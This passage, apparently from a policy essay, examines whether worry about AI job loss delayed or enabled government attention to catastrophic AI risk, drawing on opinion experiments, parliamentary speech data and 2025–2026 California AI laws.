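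The later dates slightly support the "delayed" claim. The four countries with low concern took an average of about 17 months after ChatGPT's release to create an institute. The three with medium concern took about 21, and Germany took longer still. But the difference between the low and medium groups depends on how Britain is classified. Its 2018 deal with industry included retraining under the last of four aims, so Britain could reasonably be placed in the medium group. The low group would then average 19 months, slightly longer than the medium group's 18.5.

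Other differences between the countries could easily produce gaps of this size. The United States and Britain were home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their governments had companies to negotiate with and researchers to hire. Company location can't fully explain the gaps, since Japan had no comparable laboratory and still created an institute within 15 months. But Japan chaired the Group of Seven in 2023, when the group was negotiating its code of conduct for AI developers. Britain, South Korea and France each hosted a summit, which gave them a reason to prepare an announcement. France and Germany could also leave part of the work to the European Union's AI Office.

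The institutes are not equivalent, either. Singapore gave an existing university centre a new role, which is quicker than building a team. Opening dates also don't show how many people an institute employs or whether companies let it examine their models. The eight governments didn't decide independently. Once Britain and the United States had announced institutes, others could copy the idea, so the later dates partly measure how quickly governments imitated one another.

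Eight countries are too few to separate these influences. Five yes-or-no factors, such as hosting a summit or belonging to the European Union, can combine in 32 ways, and eight countries can cover at most eight of them. Forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's also circulated everywhere, so none of the eight was free of the automation framing. We can therefore only compare governments that worried more about jobs with governments that worried less, and these dates would look much the same if even a little worry had been enough to delay all of them.

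## Whether concern about jobs displaces concern about catastrophe

The "delayed" claim depends on worry about jobs competing with worry about catastrophe, so that an official who is busy with retraining has less time or concern left for loss of control. The "enabled" claim depends on the first worry leading people to the second. Comparing countries can't show how the two worries interact within one person or one office. Researchers have tested parts of this interaction in experiments, mostly on members of the public. The largest experiments tested whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about everyday harms, but the "delayed" claim is about the reverse effect.

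### Experiments on public opinion

After ChatGPT's release, critics of the extinction warnings argued that they distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

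One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper's style so that they would differ only in content. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, or how much it would matter.

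As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. Only the second study showed a sign of displacement, as people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested (p = 0.051, when the usual threshold is 0.05). The larger third study found no such drop.

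The "delayed" claim would gain some support if headlines about immediate dangers reduced participants' concern about existential risk. But in the article's text, Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential headlines. Their data are online, so another researcher could calculate the rest, although job loss was only one of several immediate harms. The result could differ from the published one. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with, and reading about a different danger may be less likely to reduce a strong worry about something familiar than a weaker worry about something remote.

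Opinions are also weak evidence of how institutions divide their staff and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. An online essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the same experiments to support a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. That presumption may be reasonable for opinions, but the experiments did not measure how people spend their working time.

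Baobao Zhang's experiments are closer to the "delayed" claim in one respect, because they used information about automation. Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, told people about the threat automation posed to jobs and checked whether their policy views changed. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants in three studies kept their views on immigration and trade and were no more likely to support retraining. Zhang also reported no effect on support for policies that would prepare workers for technological change, in a summary quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios gave no effect sizes, and the paper had not yet passed peer review.

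If news about automation doesn't even change people's views on retraining, it seems unlikely to change their views on losing control of AI much in either direction. But a short experiment is weak evidence of how a decade of headlines about robots and jobs affected the ministers who read them.

Worry about automation may affect politics in other ways. In experiments in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, Magistro and Lee-Whiting found that policy preferences were fairly fixed, but information about costs and benefits changed how fair people thought it was for a firm to automate, which could make the issue more prominent. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people concerned about technology at work tended to favour slowing innovation, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for workers.

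Worries about jobs and about loss of control could reinforce each other if both led people to want AI developers to slow down, as some who fear loss of control already do. But most people in the study took a favourable view of new technology at work, and few supported slowing its adoption. A limit on warehouse robots also would not necessarily affect how companies train their most advanced models.

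### Job messages compared with extinction messages

The most direct comparison of messages about job loss and catastrophe is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

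Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern catastrophe, had modest appeal, so the existential risk messages may have done poorly partly because they were abstract.

These results help explain why politicians found jobs the easier subject in the 2010s. They can't show displacement, because respondents had to choose one message as the most compelling. Anyone who chose a jobs message had to reject the other three, even if hearing about jobs made them more worried about extinction. The survey also measured what people thought would motivate them, not what they later did. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Concern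 about jobs may therefore put less pressure on governments than the survey score suggests.

The same researchers summarise several years of polling since ChatGPT's release. Concern about loss of control has stayed at around 60 percent, while worry about job loss has grown in some polls. This is weak evidence against displacement in public opinion, because if worry about jobs displaced concern about loss of control, we would expect that concern to have fallen. However, the figure could also have stayed steady because news about advanced AI increased the concern while worry about jobs reduced it.

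### What draws legislators to AI policy

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

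Emails containing expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent compared with the control group, and emails containing stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. According to The Living Library, one story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators engaged with ethics as much as with competition. The emails had more effect in states with less experience of AI policy.

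These percentages are relative to the control group, so without the underlying rate they don't show how many offices responded. A click is a much smaller commitment than a new post or a bill. The emails also did not compare jobs with catastrophe, since the economic messages were about competition between countries.

Even so, the result is some evidence against a strong version of the "enabled" claim, in which only an economic subject could have persuaded politicians to learn about AI, because ethical concerns worked equally well. The effect of stories also suggests a disadvantage for people worried about loss of control. Before 2023 they had mainly thought experiments to offer a legislator, whereas somebody concerned about biased software could describe a real arrest. They would have had that disadvantage whether or not anyone was discussing jobs.

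A variation on this design could test displacement directly. Researchers could send a briefing on job loss to a random half of the offices, then invite all of them to a session on loss of control a few weeks later. Lower attendance among offices that received the briefing would point to displacement, and higher attendance would support the "enabled" claim. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

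### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Politicians have talked more about both AI and its effects on work since 2023. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI, then used a language model to identify the speeches that concerned work. These classifications matched a human coder's 97.8 percent of the time.

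Speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophic risk, so their figures can't directly show whether attention to it rose or fell. But the figures can be used to calculate what share of all speeches mentioned AI but did not concern work.

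| Share of all speeches | 2023 | Early 2026 | Early 2026 if AI's total share had not grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% | 0.36% |
| AI and all other subjects | 0.87% | 1.13% | 0.70% |
| Total | 1.06% | 1.70% | 1.06% |

Speeches about AI and subjects other than work became more common even as work took a larger share of the debate, but only because the total number of speeches grew. If the total had stayed the same, the shift towards work would have reduced the time spent on other subjects by about a fifth. This calculation is rough, because a speech that covered both unemployment and extinction would count under work, and "other subjects" includes everything from deepfakes to defence.

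The record since 2023 can't settle whether concern about jobs displaced concern about catastrophe before then, because two subjects can compete and still both gain when attention is growing quickly. In 2023 the US Senate could give jobs and long-term risk a forum each, but a ministry that employed a handful of people on AI in 2018 had to choose what they would work on. The danger of losing control of AI had also become easier to show by 2023, so it may have stayed on the agenda despite competition that would have kept it off earlier. The White House initiative of 2016 is more relevant evidence because attention was scarce then. Officials assigned jobs and general AI to separate groups but gave only the jobs report a deadline.

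In speeches about AI and work, 55.2 percent of the responses that speakers proposed involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8 percent regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent training and 2.3 percent compensation. Speakers in these parliaments have therefore treated work more often as a reason to speed up AI than to restrain it. If debates before 2023 followed the same pattern, some of what looks like attention to jobs was support for growth.

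### New laws on work and on catastrophic risk

Governments have often taken up AI's effects on jobs and its catastrophic risks at around the same time, sometimes in one document. The table lists the main steps in four places.

| Date | Place | Work | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Britain | A Commons committee lists AI's effect on employment among its main challenges | The same committee lists existential risk |
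| May 2024 | US Senate | A working group backs a bill to measure automation's effects on jobs | The group asks committees to define general AI and estimate its risks |
| August 2024 | European Union | The AI Act treats software for recruiting or monitoring staff as high-risk | The same Act creates duties for models with systemic risk |
| 2025 | California | The governor vetoes a bill on automated decisions about staff | The governor signs a law on the safety of frontier AI |
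| September 2026 | California | The governor signs three laws on AI at work | The governor signs two laws on independent audits |

California offers the clearest test because one governor decided on both kinds of bill. In 2025 Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires certain developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The same year he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated how employers used AI to hire, promote, discipline and fire people. According to HR Dive, he complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses. He objected to the bill's drafting and did not suggest that either subject mattered more.

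On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office called them the first American standards for independent audits of AI. The laws are weaker than that headline suggests. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to move some deadlines up by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing accredited auditors inside frontier AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch", which would address loss of control directly.

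On 30 September he signed the three laws on work. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes one of them as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* sets out what employers will have to do:

- **SB 947.** An employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or fire an employee must have a person check the decision against supporting information, such as personnel records.
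- **AB 1883.** Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data on activity in their nervous systems.
- **SB 951.** When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must identify the affected occupations, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology.

Only SB 951 concerns job loss from automation, while the other two bills address unfair treatment and surveillance. SB 947 was also narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed, which covered nearly all employment decisions and applied to independent contractors. That difference may explain why he changed his mind better than any new concern about jobs does.

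Jobs and catastrophic risk seem to have competed only mildly for time in Sacramento. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state's union federation sponsored SB 947, a bill on dismissals, and the main business lobby, CalChamber, led the opposition. The federation's work on the bill would have taken little time away from people who work on catastrophic risk. However, a legislature with this many bills and outside advocates has little in common with a government appointing its first AI official.

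Washington had no comparable pair of laws by then, and in September Newsom criticised Donald Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules.

### Politicians who came to AI through jobs

A more specific version of the "enabled" claim is that concern about jobs leads politicians to concern about catastrophe. A politician takes up AI because constituents might lose work, learns how the technology is developing, meets researchers and begins to take loss of control seriously. If this is right, there should be politicians who worried about jobs first and loss of control later, and some sign that the first concern led to the second.

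Senator Bernie Sanders is a partial example of how concern about jobs can lead to a measure that some people worried about catastrophe would also support. Chueri and Törnberg report that he warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. Companies train advanced models in such centres, so a halt would probably slow frontier AI whatever its sponsors' motives. This isn't evidence that concern about jobs led to concern about catastrophe, because a politician could want the moratorium for the sake of jobs alone.

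Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 813 on auditing, SB 947, and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. The California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* describes SB 947 as his attempt to stop employers from relying solely on an AI system to dismiss or discipline someone. His record shows that one legislator can pursue both subjects at once, but we can't tell from it which interest came first.

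The older cases are mixed. Todd Young and Maria Cantwell loosely fit the gateway argument, because after their 2017 bill they supported funding for the American safety institute. The argument does not fit Stephen Metcalfe, a British MP who came to AI through jobs but in 2023 called the loss-of-control scenario unrealistic.

A few examples can't show how often concern about jobs leads politicians to concern about catastrophic risk, because those who took up jobs and stopped there go unnoticed in discussions of catastrophic risk. A fairer test would be to list every legislator who sponsored a bill on automation before 2023, and compare the share who later supported measures on loss of control with the share among colleagues who had shown no interest in automation.

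Trippenbach and colleagues make a version of the argument about policies rather than people, suggesting that pressure over everyday harms could produce general safeguards that also help with catastrophic risks, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of one environmental agenda. They don't think this will happen automatically, and they warn that campaigns could stall at symbolic bans or age limits on chatbots.

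Their worked example, suicide linked to chatbots, supports the argument better than job loss would. If a chatbot endangers a child, the obvious response is to examine the chatbot. SB 1119, one of the child safety laws California passed in 2026, requires independent audits of companion chatbots, much like the audits people want for frontier models. If a competent AI system replaces a clerk, nothing is wrong with the system, so a government is more likely to offer retraining or require notice of the layoff. SB 951 requires employers to describe the technology that replaces their staff but doesn't require anyone to test it. Concern about jobs could still make AI matter to voters, but the policies it directly leads to give a government little practice in assessing dangerous models.

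Party politics may also limit how far concern about jobs leads politicians to concern about catastrophe. In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, about nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work described a threat, and the radical left's main response was regulation or restriction. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly saw an opportunity. If politicians come to AI safety mainly through concern about jobs, most may be on the left, and their opponents might start to treat safety as a left-wing cause.

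### Safety experts who write about work

Influence also runs in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the scientific review that began at Bletchley Park, cites research on labour markets, including Daniel Susskind's book *A World Without Work*, papers on work and growth in a world with general AI, and an evaluation of American training programmes for people who had lost their jobs. The report thus draws on the same kind of economics that officials were reading in 2016.

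Some safety researchers, such as those at the Cambridge existential risk centre, had been interested in jobs for years and evidently don't think the subject competes with catastrophic risk. Others may raise job loss for tactical reasons, since Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with worries the public already has.

The evidence above doesn't show whether people who worked on jobs before 2023 were equally open to concerns about safety, which matters for the claim that the jobs framing delayed policy. A labour ministry paper from that period that discussed loss of control as a serious risk would be more useful evidence than another safety report with a chapter on employment. The German labour ministry's AI observatory would be a good place to look for one.
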